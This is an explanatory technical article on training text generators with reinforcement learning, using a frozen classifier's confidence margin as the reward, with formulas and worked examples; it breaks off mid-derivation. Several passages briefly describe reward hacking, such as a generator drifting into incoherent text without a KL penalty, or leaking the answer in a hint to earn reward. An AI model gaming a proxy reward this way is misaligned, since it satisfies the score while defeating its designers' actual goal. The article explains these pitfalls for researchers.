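# Classifier confidence margins as rewards for training text generators

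## How a classifier can train a text generator

Conditional text generation is the task of producing text that meets a stated condition, such as a reply in a formal register or a story with a happy ending. A language model, which assigns a probability to every text it might write, can learn such a task from enough examples. When examples are scarce but the condition can be tested, reinforcement learning is an alternative. The model writes a text, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and a training rule makes highly rewarded texts more likely.

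A text classifier can supply the reward for training a language model, which is called the generator, or the policy in reinforcement learning. The classifier scores each of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Its confidence margin is the score of the wanted label (the target) minus the score of the highest-scoring other label (the runner-up). With this margin as the reward, training favours texts that the classifier clearly assigns to the target label. The classifier is trained beforehand and stays frozen while the generator trains.

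The running example is a film review that opens "I expected very little from this sequel, and". The generator has to continue it so that the review reads as positive.

### One training step

In each training step, the generator samples a continuation of a review one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from its own probabilities. It might produce "the first hour proved me wrong". The classifier takes the whole review as input and outputs a score for each label, and a formula turns those scores into a single reward. An optimiser then adjusts the generator's weights to make this continuation more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. Because the classifier's weights never change, a given text gets the same reward throughout training.

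Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 with rewards from a classifier. They gave GPT-2 book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it add 24 more. The classifier that provided the reward had been trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. A typical run used two million continuations. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) describes the same cycle of sampling, scoring and updating for small language models pretrained on speech addressed to children. One of its reward models classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

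### Logits and softmax

A classifier's raw scores are its logits. They can be any real numbers, and a function known as softmax converts them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of label $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the continued film review these scores:

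| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Exponential | 7.389 | 2.718 | 0.368 |
| Probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

The runner-up is "neutral", so the margin is about 0.45 in probabilities and 1.0 in logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities in the bottom row, and a gap of 1.0 between two logits always makes one probability $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ times the other. With only two labels, the logit margin equals the log odds of the target, which Ziegler and colleagues used as the reward.

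Softmax also flattens near certainty. Raising the "positive" logit from 2 to 3 lifts its probability from 0.705 to 0.867, but raising it from 6 to 7 adds less than half a percentage point.

### Why the reward needs a policy gradient

Neural networks usually learn by differentiation. The optimiser computes how a small change in each weight would change the final score, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This works within the generator and within the classifier, but it fails between them, where the generator's probabilities become words.

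Suppose the generator gives "superb" and "dull" a probability of 0.5 each and draws "dull". A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities to 0.501 and 0.499. The drawn word is almost certainly still "dull", so the classifier's input and the reward stay the same. A larger change eventually flips the word and makes the reward jump, so the reward has no slope for training to follow. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, explain that sampling from a discrete distribution is not smooth in the distribution's parameters, so the gradient of the reward for a sampled sentence is undefined.

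The average reward over all the texts that the generator might write, however, is smooth. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a generator with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after input $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. The average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The frozen classifier does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can replace $\nabla \pi$ with $\pi \nabla \log \pi$:

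$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

We can't enumerate every possible text, but the right-hand side is an average over texts sampled from the generator, so we can estimate it from a few samples. This average is the policy gradient, and estimating it requires only the classifier's output, not its derivative.

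The identity is easy to check with two words. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of "superb" through the logistic function, and the rewards are 0.65 for "superb" and −0.20 for "dull". Differentiating the average reward directly gives $p(1-p)(0.65 + 0.20)$, which is 0.2125 at $p = 0.5$. With sampling, the gradient of the log probability is $1-p = 0.5$ for "superb" and $-p = -0.5$ for "dull". Half the draws contribute $0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.325$ and the other half $-0.20 \times -0.5 = 0.10$. Both contributions are positive, so either draw makes "superb" more likely, and their average is again 0.2125.

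Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this family of rules under the name REINFORCE. Each weight changes by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward and $b$ a baseline. Williams proved that, when all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. An episodic version covers tasks in which many choices precede a single reward. A text generator is in that position, since the classifier scores the text only after the last word. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so in the basic method every token shares the same reward, including the ones that had nothing to do with the sentiment.

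### Baseline, PPO, GRPO and KL penalty

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before the update, and the difference is called the advantage. Suppose recent continuations of the film review have averaged a reward of 0.25, and a new one earns 0.10. Without a baseline, the update makes this continuation more likely because 0.10 is positive, even though it is worse than usual. With a baseline of 0.25, the advantage is −0.15 and the update makes it less likely. The baseline does not change the average gradient, provided it does not depend on the sampled text. The extra term is $b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The baseline reduces how much individual updates vary around that average.

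Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) allows several updates on one batch of sampled texts, which saves sampling time. After the first update the generator no longer matches the version that wrote the batch, so PPO multiplies the advantage $A$ by the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one. It also caps the benefit of moving that ratio far from 1:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

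With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more probable than when the generator sampled it. PPO for language models usually includes a value network, which predicts the eventual reward at each token and serves as a learned baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this network is itself a large language model trained alongside the generator, so it uses more memory and adds complexity.

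Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with the value network. It samples several texts for the same input and compares them with one another. The advantage of text $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four continuations with rewards 0.65, 0.45, 0.10 and −0.20 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so their advantages are roughly 1.23, 0.61, −0.46 and −1.38. The rest of GRPO, including clipping, resembles PPO. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a GRPO variant without the normalisation terms, and with one update per batch, is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as baseline. GRPO was first used for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as whether an answer is correct.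 *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that it also suits graded scores for open-ended text, and a classifier margin is such a score.

The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, charges the generator for drifting away from its starting model. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the classifier's reward $r$:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho_0(y \mid x)}$$

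Here $\rho_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained generator gives a continuation four times the probability that the starting model did, then $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.14. The penalty is important for the film review because a sentiment classifier doesn't measure grammar or whether the continuation follows from the opening. Ziegler and colleagues write that optimising their sentiment reward without the constraint would lead to incoherent text. They treat the penalty as part of the task's definition, because the classifier only rewards sentiment and staying close to the starting model keeps the text coherent and on topic. Standard GRPO puts the same penalty in the loss function instead of the reward.

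Many recent projects leave the penalty out. The textbook attributes this to the spread of reasoning training, where a program can check the final answer. That is a weak reason to drop the penalty when the reward comes from a learned classifier, because the classifier's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. Other methods can replace the penalty. For example, *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* adds a small amount of ordinary language-model training to each update to limit drift.

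### Scoring the text, or answering with its help

In the film-review example, the classifier scores a property of the generated text itself, as it would for topic, formality or grammaticality. A generator can also be trained to write text that helps a frozen classifier label another text correctly. For example, a sentiment classifier may well mislabel the review "I checked my watch four times before the interval", because it contains no openly negative word. A generator could write a hint to place in front of the review, with the classifier's margin for "negative" as the reward. The hint itself need not sound negative, because the target label is the correct label for the review. The target therefore varies from input to input.

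*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a small generator along these lines. The generator writes hints for three models that answer questions about images, and training compares each model's answers with and without the hint. A hint can correct a wrong answer, preserve a right one, make a right one wrong, or leave a wrong one wrong. These categories depend only on the final answers, so they miss hints that move a model only part of the way toward a different answer, which a margin would detect.

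The choice affects how far one can trust the reward. A classifier that scores the text's own style usually stands in for human readers, and it can be a poor substitute. When Ziegler and colleagues asked people which continuations were more "positive and happy", they preferred those from a model trained on human comparisons to those from the model trained on the sentiment classifier 77% of the time. Some of that gap may come from applying a classifier of product reviews to fiction, so the figure does not show that classifiers in general do this badly. With hints, the frozen model can be the one the hints are meant to help. The reward then measures the goal directly, at least for that model, but the easiest way for the generator to earn a high reward is to give the answer away.

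### Early systems, 2016–2020

The systems described here are outdated, but their rewards resemble those used today. Apart from GPT-2 in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, their generators were small recurrent networks, which current language models far surpass.

Hendricks and colleagues wanted to generate sentences explaining why a photograph shows a particular bird species, using a dataset of 200 species and 11,788 images. An ordinary captioning model tends to write sentences like "this is a large bird with a white neck", which is true of several species. They therefore trained a classifier to guess the species from a sentence alone, froze it, and rewarded the generator with the probability the classifier gave to the correct species, while also training the generator on human-written descriptions as usual. Although the classifier was right on only 22% of unseen human sentences, against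 0.5% for blind guessing, adding the reward raised CIDEr, a measure of phrases shared with human descriptions, from 44.7 to 56.7 among models that received the species label as input. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' explanations on 91 images, with mixed results. The reward improved the average rank from 2.97 to 2.78 for models with the label, but worsened it from 3.11 to 3.22 for models without.

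*Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of using a model's answers to train a text generator. The generator wrote questions about a passage, a pretrained question-answering model tried to answer them, and the reward was the overlap between the model's answer and the intended one. Yuan, Wang and colleagues foresaw that the generator could earn reward by including the answer in the question, so they blocked it from copying the answer's words from the passage.

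By 2019 much of this work concerned style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) is a recent example that uses PPO to change the sentiment and readability of texts. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) combined two rewards. The style reward was a frozen classifier's probability for the target style, and the content reward was the probability that a second model assigned to the original sentence given the rewritten one. On restaurant reviews, an evaluation classifier assigned the target sentiment to 85.6% of their outputs but only 74.0% of human rewrites, although it was 95% accurate on the dataset's own sentences. Luo and colleagues suggest that rewrites which change only a few words can mislead a classifier,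 which would make style classifiers least reliable on the kind of text that style-transfer generators produce.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) reports that training a style classifier only in advance was not enough to bring the output into the target style. The system therefore kept training the classifier, using human sentences as positive examples and the generator's sentences as negative ones. Luo and colleagues succeeded with a frozen classifier the same year, but they also interleaved supervised training on synthetic sentence pairs, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of freezing.

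In *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020) trained a generator on real sentence pairs. They used the policy gradient only to reward content, measured by word overlap with a reference rewrite (BLEU), and added the classifier's score as a separate loss on the generator's most probable output. For informal-to-formal rewriting, this loss raised the share of outputs classified as formal from 77.4% to 80.1%, as measured by the same classifier used in training, and lowered BLEU from 0.263 to 0.240.

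## How the margin is computed and how its versions differ

A margin reward subtracts a score for the other labels from the target label's score. The scores can be probabilities or logits, and the subtracted score can be that of the runner-up, of all the other labels combined, or their average. Another function can then map the result to a fixed range. In the formulas below, $t$ is the target label, $K$ is the number of labels, and $z_k$ and $p_k$ are the logit and probability of label $k$. The last column gives each formula's value for the film review, whose logits are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0.

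| Reward | Formula | Range | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability margin over the runner-up | $p_t - \max_{k \neq t} p_k$ | −1 to 1 | 0.45 |
| Target probability minus the sum of the others | $p_t - \sum_{k \neq t} p_k$ | −1 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Logit margin over the runner-up | $z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k$ | unbounded | 1.00 |
| Log odds against all others | $z_t - \log \sum_{k \neq t} e^{z_k}$ | unbounded | 0.87 |
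| Target logit minus the mean of the others | $z_t - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq t} z_k$ | unbounded | 2.00 |
| Sign of the margin | $\operatorname{sgn}(z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k)$ | −1, 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Tanh of the margin | $\tanh(z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k)$ | −1 to 1 | 0.76 |

Subtracting the probabilities of all the other labels from the target label's probability $p_t$ gives $p_t - (1 - p_t) = 2p_t - 1$, because probabilities sum to 1. This margin therefore carries the same information as $p_t$, however many labels there are. The log odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, make the same comparison on an unbounded scale. The logit margin is the log of the ratio of $p_t$ to the probability of the most likely other label. With $K$ labels, it exceeds the log odds by at most $\log(K-1)$, and it reaches that limit when all the other labels are equally likely.

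The versions also differ in when the reward is positive. All the forms that use the runner-up are positive exactly when the target is the classifier's top label. The log odds and the margin over the sum are positive only when the target has more than half the probability. The margin over the mean can be positive even when the target is not the top label. If the target is "positive" and the logits are 1.0 for "positive", 2.0 for "neutral" and −6.0 for "negative", the mean of the others is −2.0 and the reward is 3.0, although the top label is "neutral". This version also rewards lowering the logit of a label that was already unlikely. In the film review example, lowering the "negative" logit from −1 to −5 doubles the reward to 4.0, while the probability of "positive" rises only from 0.705 to 0.731.

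Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, trained a generator to write prompts, using the probability margin over the runner-up as the basis for its reward. They multiplied negative margins by 180 and positive ones by 200, so a margin of −0.01 gives a reward of −1.8 and a margin of 0.01 gives 2.0. They offer this as an example of a reward with a large sudden increase for success, but the formula has no jump at zero, only a slope that becomes 11% steeper. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) uses the same formula and weights.

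The tanh form comes from Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *RAINIER*, where a generator writes a piece of background knowledge to help a frozen model answer a multiple-choice question. Let $m_1$ be the correct answer's score margin with the knowledge and $m_0$ its margin without. The reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(m_1) - \tanh(m_0)\big]$$

If the knowledge moves the margin from −0.5 to 1.0, the reward is about 0.61. The reward approaches 1 when the knowledge turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one, and −1 when it does the reverse. Liu and colleagues call tanh a "smoothed sign function". The $m_0$ term doesn't depend on the generated text, so it acts as a baseline, and group normalisation over texts for the same question would cancel it.

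### Why the target's logit needs a rival

A reward based on the target's logit alone would depend on the common level of all the logits, which classifier training leaves arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit of the film review would raise the target's logit from 2 to 7 without changing the probabilities. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of the correct label. Because this loss depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't fix the common level of the logits, which can vary from text to text. A generator rewarded with the raw logit could therefore gain by writing texts that raise all the logits together.

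Adding 5 to every logit leaves the logit margin, the log odds and the mean form unchanged, because each subtracts a quantity that also rises by 5.

We can compute a logit margin from log probabilities alone. The log probability of a label is its logit minus a constant shared by all the labels, so differences between log probabilities equal differences between logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same fact to show that log probabilities can replace logits when rescaling a classifier's confidence. In practice, rounding limits this method. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log odds pass about 17, and in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, common in language models, once they pass about 6. Beyond that point the probability no longer distinguishes one text from another, so it is safer to use the logits where they are available.

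Some two-label classifiers output a single logit and pass it through the logistic function, or sigmoid, which *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) describes as the two-label case of softmax. These classifiers' raw logit works well as a reward because it already equals the log odds.

### Two labels: one ranking, different spacing

With two labels there is only one rival, and the different forms are functions of a single number. Let $m = z_t - z_o$ be the logit margin over the other label $o$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_t}$ gives

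$$p = \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t} + e^{z_o}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} = \sigma(m)$$

The other label has probability $1 - p$, so the probability margin is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 = \frac{1 - e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

where the last step multiplies the top and bottom by $e^{m/2}$. Taking logs of the first equation gives the log probability, $\log p = -\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The log odds are $m$ itself, and so is the mean form.

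As $m$ grows, the probability margin rises with slope $2p(1-p)$ and the log probability with slope $1-p$. Both slopes are always positive. If one text has a higher logit margin than another, it therefore has a higher probability, probability margin and log probability too. The spacing is another matter:

| Logit margin | Probability | Probability margin | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | −0.964 | −4.018 |
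| −2 | 0.119 | −0.762 | −2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 | −0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.964 | −0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.995 | −0.002 |

The probability margin flattens at both ends, so it barely distinguishes a very bad text from a slightly better one. The log probability flattens only at the top. The logit margin never flattens, so a step from 4 to 6 counts as much as one from 0 to 2. The sign keeps the least information, only whether the margin is positive or negative. The tanh of the logit margin lies between the sign and the probability margin. With two labels, $\tanh(m)$ equals the probability margin after all the logits are doubled.

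The choice of scale can greatly change how confidence scores are distributed. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a study of how to tell which examples were used to train a classifier, plots an image classifier's confidence in the correct label. The probabilities concentrate around 0 and 1, while the log odds of the same predictions roughly follow a bell curve.

Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021), in *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, rewarded rewrites with the target style's probability minus the source style's. With two styles this is $2p - 1$, a stretched and shifted copy of the plain probability. Group normalisation erases the difference. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities in a group, the margins have mean $2\mu - 1$ and standard deviation $2s$, so the advantage of text $i$ is

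$$\frac{(2p_i - 1) - (2\mu - 1)}{2s} = \frac{p_i - \mu}{s}$$

With two labels, the probability margin is 2p − 1, where p is the classifier's probability for the target label. Group normalisation removes both the shift and the scaling, so the margin gives the same advantage as p itself, and an experiment that compares the two rewards can measure only random variation between runs. Without group normalisation, subtracting 1 acts as a built-in baseline, and doubling p makes any KL penalty relatively weaker.

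Except in exact ties, group normalisation also makes the sign of the margin identical to the common reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the sign is twice that reward minus 1.

### Three labels can reverse the ranking

Researchers encountered this difference earlier in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next, usually those a classifier is least certain about. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) points out that with two labels, the top probability, the gap between the top two probabilities and the entropy (how evenly the probability spreads over the labels) are equivalent measures of uncertainty. *Active Learning in Physics* (2023) explains that the measures differ with more labels, because the top probability ignores how the remaining probability is divided.

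Suppose the target is "positive", and a classifier gives "positive", "neutral" and "negative" probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for continuation A of the film review, and 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 for continuation B.

| Reward | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Probability margin over the runner-up | 0.01 | 0.175 | B |
| Target probability minus the sum of the others | 0.00 | −0.10 | A |
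| Logit margin over the runner-up | 0.02 | 0.49 | B |
| Log odds against all others | 0.00 | −0.20 | A |
| Target logit minus the mean of the others | 1.97 | 0.49 | A |
| Sign of the margin | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Tanh of the margin | 0.02 | 0.46 | B |

Group normalisation doesn't remove the difference between these forms. If A and B are the only two texts in a group, the plain probability gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, while the probability margin over the runner-up gives the reverse. The choice of form therefore determines whether the generator learns to write more like A or more like B.

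Which ranking is better depends on the designer's aim. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, A has a 50% chance of being positive and B only 45%, so a designer who cares about the text's actual sentiment should use the probability. The case for the margin is stronger when the aim is to make a frozen model output a particular label, as with the hints for hard-to-classify reviews, because only the top label counts. A tiny change in A's scores would switch its label to "neutral", but B's would stay positive.

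How far can the two forms drift apart? For a target probability $p$, the margin over the runner-up is smallest when one rival holds all the remaining probability and largest when the rivals share it equally:

$$2p - 1 \;\le\; p_t - \max_{k \neq t} p_k \;\le\; p - \frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

With three labels and $p = 0.45$, the margin can lie anywhere from −0.10 to 0.175. At $p = 0.95$, the range is 0.90 to 0.925. So on the probability scale, the choice of rival matters mostly for texts that the classifier labels with low confidence. On the logit scale, it can matter at any level of confidence, because the gap between the logit margin and the log odds can reach $\log(K-1)$, which is 0.69 for three labels and 2.56 for fourteen.

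### The hinge loss is a margin with a ceiling

Deng and colleagues describe their margin as similar to the hinge loss, a classic training loss for classifiers. For a logit margin $m$ and a required gap of 1, the hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1 - m)$$

A classifier trained this way is penalized unless the correct label's score is at least 1 higher than every other label's. The negative of the hinge loss, used as a reward, rises with the margin until $m = 1$ and then stays flat. The film review, with its logit margin of exactly 1.0, would already receive the maximum reward. With an uncapped logit margin, the reward keeps rising as the text becomes more positive.

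For the probability margin that Deng and colleagues used, the margin reward and the hinge reward (the negative of the hinge loss) differ only by a constant when the required gap is 1. A probability margin never exceeds 1, so the hinge reward is always the margin minus 1 and its ceiling has no effect. A ceiling that does limit the reward requires a smaller gap, such as 0.5.

*GROOT* (2022) applies a hinge to the generator's own probabilities. It compares an output $y$ with a corrected version $y^+$ that has a higher reward:

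$$\max\big(0,\ g - \log p(y^+ \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

The required gap $g$ is proportional to the difference in reward. Training stops pushing the two versions apart once the corrected one is sufficiently more probable. In work on hinge losses, "margin" often means this required gap, whereas in a margin reward it means the gap the classifier actually shows.

### Calibration and temperature

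All forms of the margin except the sign depend on how confident the classifier is, and many classifiers are too confident. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so 80% of the texts it labels with a probability of 0.8 should have that label. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. Suppose a classifier's predictions for 100 reviews fall into two bins. One has 60 reviews, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 85%, and the other has 40, with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%.

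Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported a calibration error of 6.6% for a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and 8.0% for one that sorted news articles into 20 categories. They observed that a network that already gets nearly every training example right can still lower its loss by pushing its logits further apart, which makes it more confident. To correct this, they used temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$, chosen to fit labelled examples held out from training. This reduced the two errors to 1.8% and 4.1%. The text classifiers they tested are now obsolete, but Mattei and Loureiro still call temperature scaling the most popular calibration method.

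An overconfident classifier stretches logit margins and saturates probability margins. Suppose two texts have logit margins of 6 and 8 under a two-label classifier. Their probability margins are 0.995 and 0.999, a difference of 0.004. If the calibrated temperature is 2, the logit margins shrink to 3 and 4, and the probability margins become 0.905 and 0.964. The difference between the probability margins is then 0.059, about fourteen times as large.

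With group normalisation, the temperature $T$ does not affect the advantages computed from the logit margin, because dividing every margin by $T$ also divides their mean and standard deviation by $T$. Without normalisation, an overconfident classifier produces larger rewards, which a smaller learning rate and a stronger KL penalty can offset. For the probability margin, temperature changes the relative spacing of the texts' rewards, which rescaling cannot undo.

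Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the order of the labels for one text. With three or more labels, however, it can change which text has the higher target probability. Suppose a second classifier produces the same logits for continuations A and B, multiplied by 2. The probability of "positive" becomes 0.51 for A and 0.57 for B, so B now ranks first under the plain probability. The logit margins double to 0.04 and 0.98 and stay in the same order. As the logits grow, the largest non-target logit dominates the sum over the non-target labels, and the ranking by probability approaches the ranking by logit margin. Whether the reward compares the target with the runner-up or with all the other labels therefore matters less when the classifier is more overconfident.

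### How calibrated are current classifiers?

Language models that serve as classifiers have the same weakness. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation across a wide range of tasks that found them almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) gave models labelled examples in the prompt and measured average calibration errors of 18.3% for Phi-4-mini and 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, they describe Qwen3.5-9B as already reasonably well calibrated.

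Dhar and colleagues reduced those errors to 6.1% and 4.5% with a small network that takes the model's probabilities on the labelled examples, estimates the chance that the next answer is right, and sets the temperature to match. In a reward classifier, giving each text its own temperature can change the ranking of texts even under the logit margin, which a single shared temperature cannot do. Whether the new ranking is better depends on how accurate the network's estimates are for generated text, and Dhar and colleagues did not design it for that use.

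The way a classifier was trained matters a great deal. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 500 labelled examples, either by ordinary supervised training on the answers or by GRPO with a reward for correct answers. These are the results of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe:

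| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 16.2% |
| Supervised | 83.7% | 3.5% |
| GRPO | 87.8% | 12.2% |

The untrained and GRPO-trained versions of the judge gave most of their answers a probability near 1. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. That reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability is weak evidence of whether the answer is correct. A probability margin from such a judge therefore carries little information beyond its sign. For a graded reward, the supervised classifier is probably the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

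A classifier that is well calibrated on human text may also be poorly calibrated on generated text. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises earlier findings that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when inputs differ from the training data. A generator's texts change throughout training, so a temperature fitted beforehand may be wrong by the end.

### Labels that are not mutually exclusive

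Softmax makes the label probabilities sum to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. That suits "positive" and "negative", but a film review can be both positive and funny. Classifiers for labels that can apply together usually give each label its own sigmoid, so the probabilities are independent and need not sum to 1.

A margin over the runner-up makes little sense when a text can have several labels at once. If a review scores 0.9 for "positive" and 0.8 for "funny", its margin for "positive" is 0.1. Removing the jokes might lower "funny" to 0.2 and raise the margin to 0.7, although the review has become no more positive. The margin should instead compare "positive" with "not positive", as in the two-label case. The label's logit is then its log odds, and $2p - 1$ is its probability margin. If the designer wants a positive review without jokes, the reward can subtract the logit for "funny".

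Labels can also overlap in meaning even though the classifier treats them as exclusive. Suppose a five-point classifier gives a review 0.40 for "great", 0.45 for "good", 0.10 for "okay", 0.03 for "bad" and 0.02 for "terrible". With "great" as the target, the margin is −0.05, and it would be the same if "terrible" had the 0.45 instead of "good". A designer who would accept either "great" or "good" should add their probabilities before taking the margin. Their combined probability is 0.85, and subtracting the 0.10 for "okay" gives a margin of 0.75.

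### Verbalisers: words as labels

A language model can classify text without a separate set of label outputs. One places the text in a template, such as a review followed by "It was", and compares the model's probabilities for verbalisers, which are words that stand for the labels. Deng and colleagues used "terrible" and "great" for two-label sentiment, and "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Tech" for news topics.

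The model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so the label words usually get only part of it. Suppose "great" has a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.02 after one review, and 0.30 and 0.20 after another. The raw probability margins are 0.04 and 0.10, so the second review scores higher. If each pair of probabilities is rescaled to sum to 1, the margins become 0.50 and 0.20, and the first review scores higher. The raw margin partly rewards texts that make any verdict word likely to come next. The logit margins are 1.10 and 0.41 with or without rescaling, because they depend only on the ratio of the two words' probabilities.

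Models also give some words higher probabilities regardless of the text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* notes that "calibration" sometimes refers to removing this bias, which is a different problem from overconfidence. If a model's logit for "great" is 0.8 higher than its logit for "terrible" even after an empty review, every logit margin for "great" is about 0.8 too high. With two labels and one target, group normalisation cancels this constant, but it does not correct the margin's sign, so a slightly negative review would still be classified as positive.

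Deng and colleagues tested three pairs of words for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. With a hand-written prompt, the frozen model's accuracy was 82.8% for "terrible" and "great", 79.7% for "bad" and "good", and 76.8% for "negative" and "positive", the literal names of the labels. With prompts from their trained generator, all three pairs scored between 91.2% and 92.8%. Training the generator with a poor pair seems to make up for most of the lost accuracy. But this helps only when the generator writes the classifier's prompt. When the classifier instead judges the generated text, a poor pair makes the reward less accurate.

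Labels longer than one token need an extra step. Dhar and colleagues mention a banking task in which the labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined" start with the same token, so that token can't distinguish them. They arrange the labels in a tree whose branches are tokens, and run the model along the branches to find each label's probability. Yaldiz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each option a letter and using only the letter's probability.

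Liu and colleagues instead score an answer by its average log probability per token. Without averaging, long answers would score worse merely because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. But averaging also shrinks the margins. If two four-token answers differ by 2.0 in total log probability, their averages differ by only 0.5, which has the same effect as giving the classifier a temperature of 4. A tanh margin would be 0.96 for the totals and 0.46 for the averages. Because the divisor grows with length, questions with long answers tend to produce weaker rewards than questions with short ones.

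## What text each form of the reward favours

When training includes a KL penalty, the best possible generator has an exact formula. It depends only on the starting model, the reward and the penalty strength $\beta$, so we can compare the forms of the margin without training anything.

### The optimum of reward minus KL

For one input, let $q(y)$ be the probability that a generator gives to text $y$, $\rho_0(y)$ the starting model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model:

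$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{\rho_0(y)}$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to 1:

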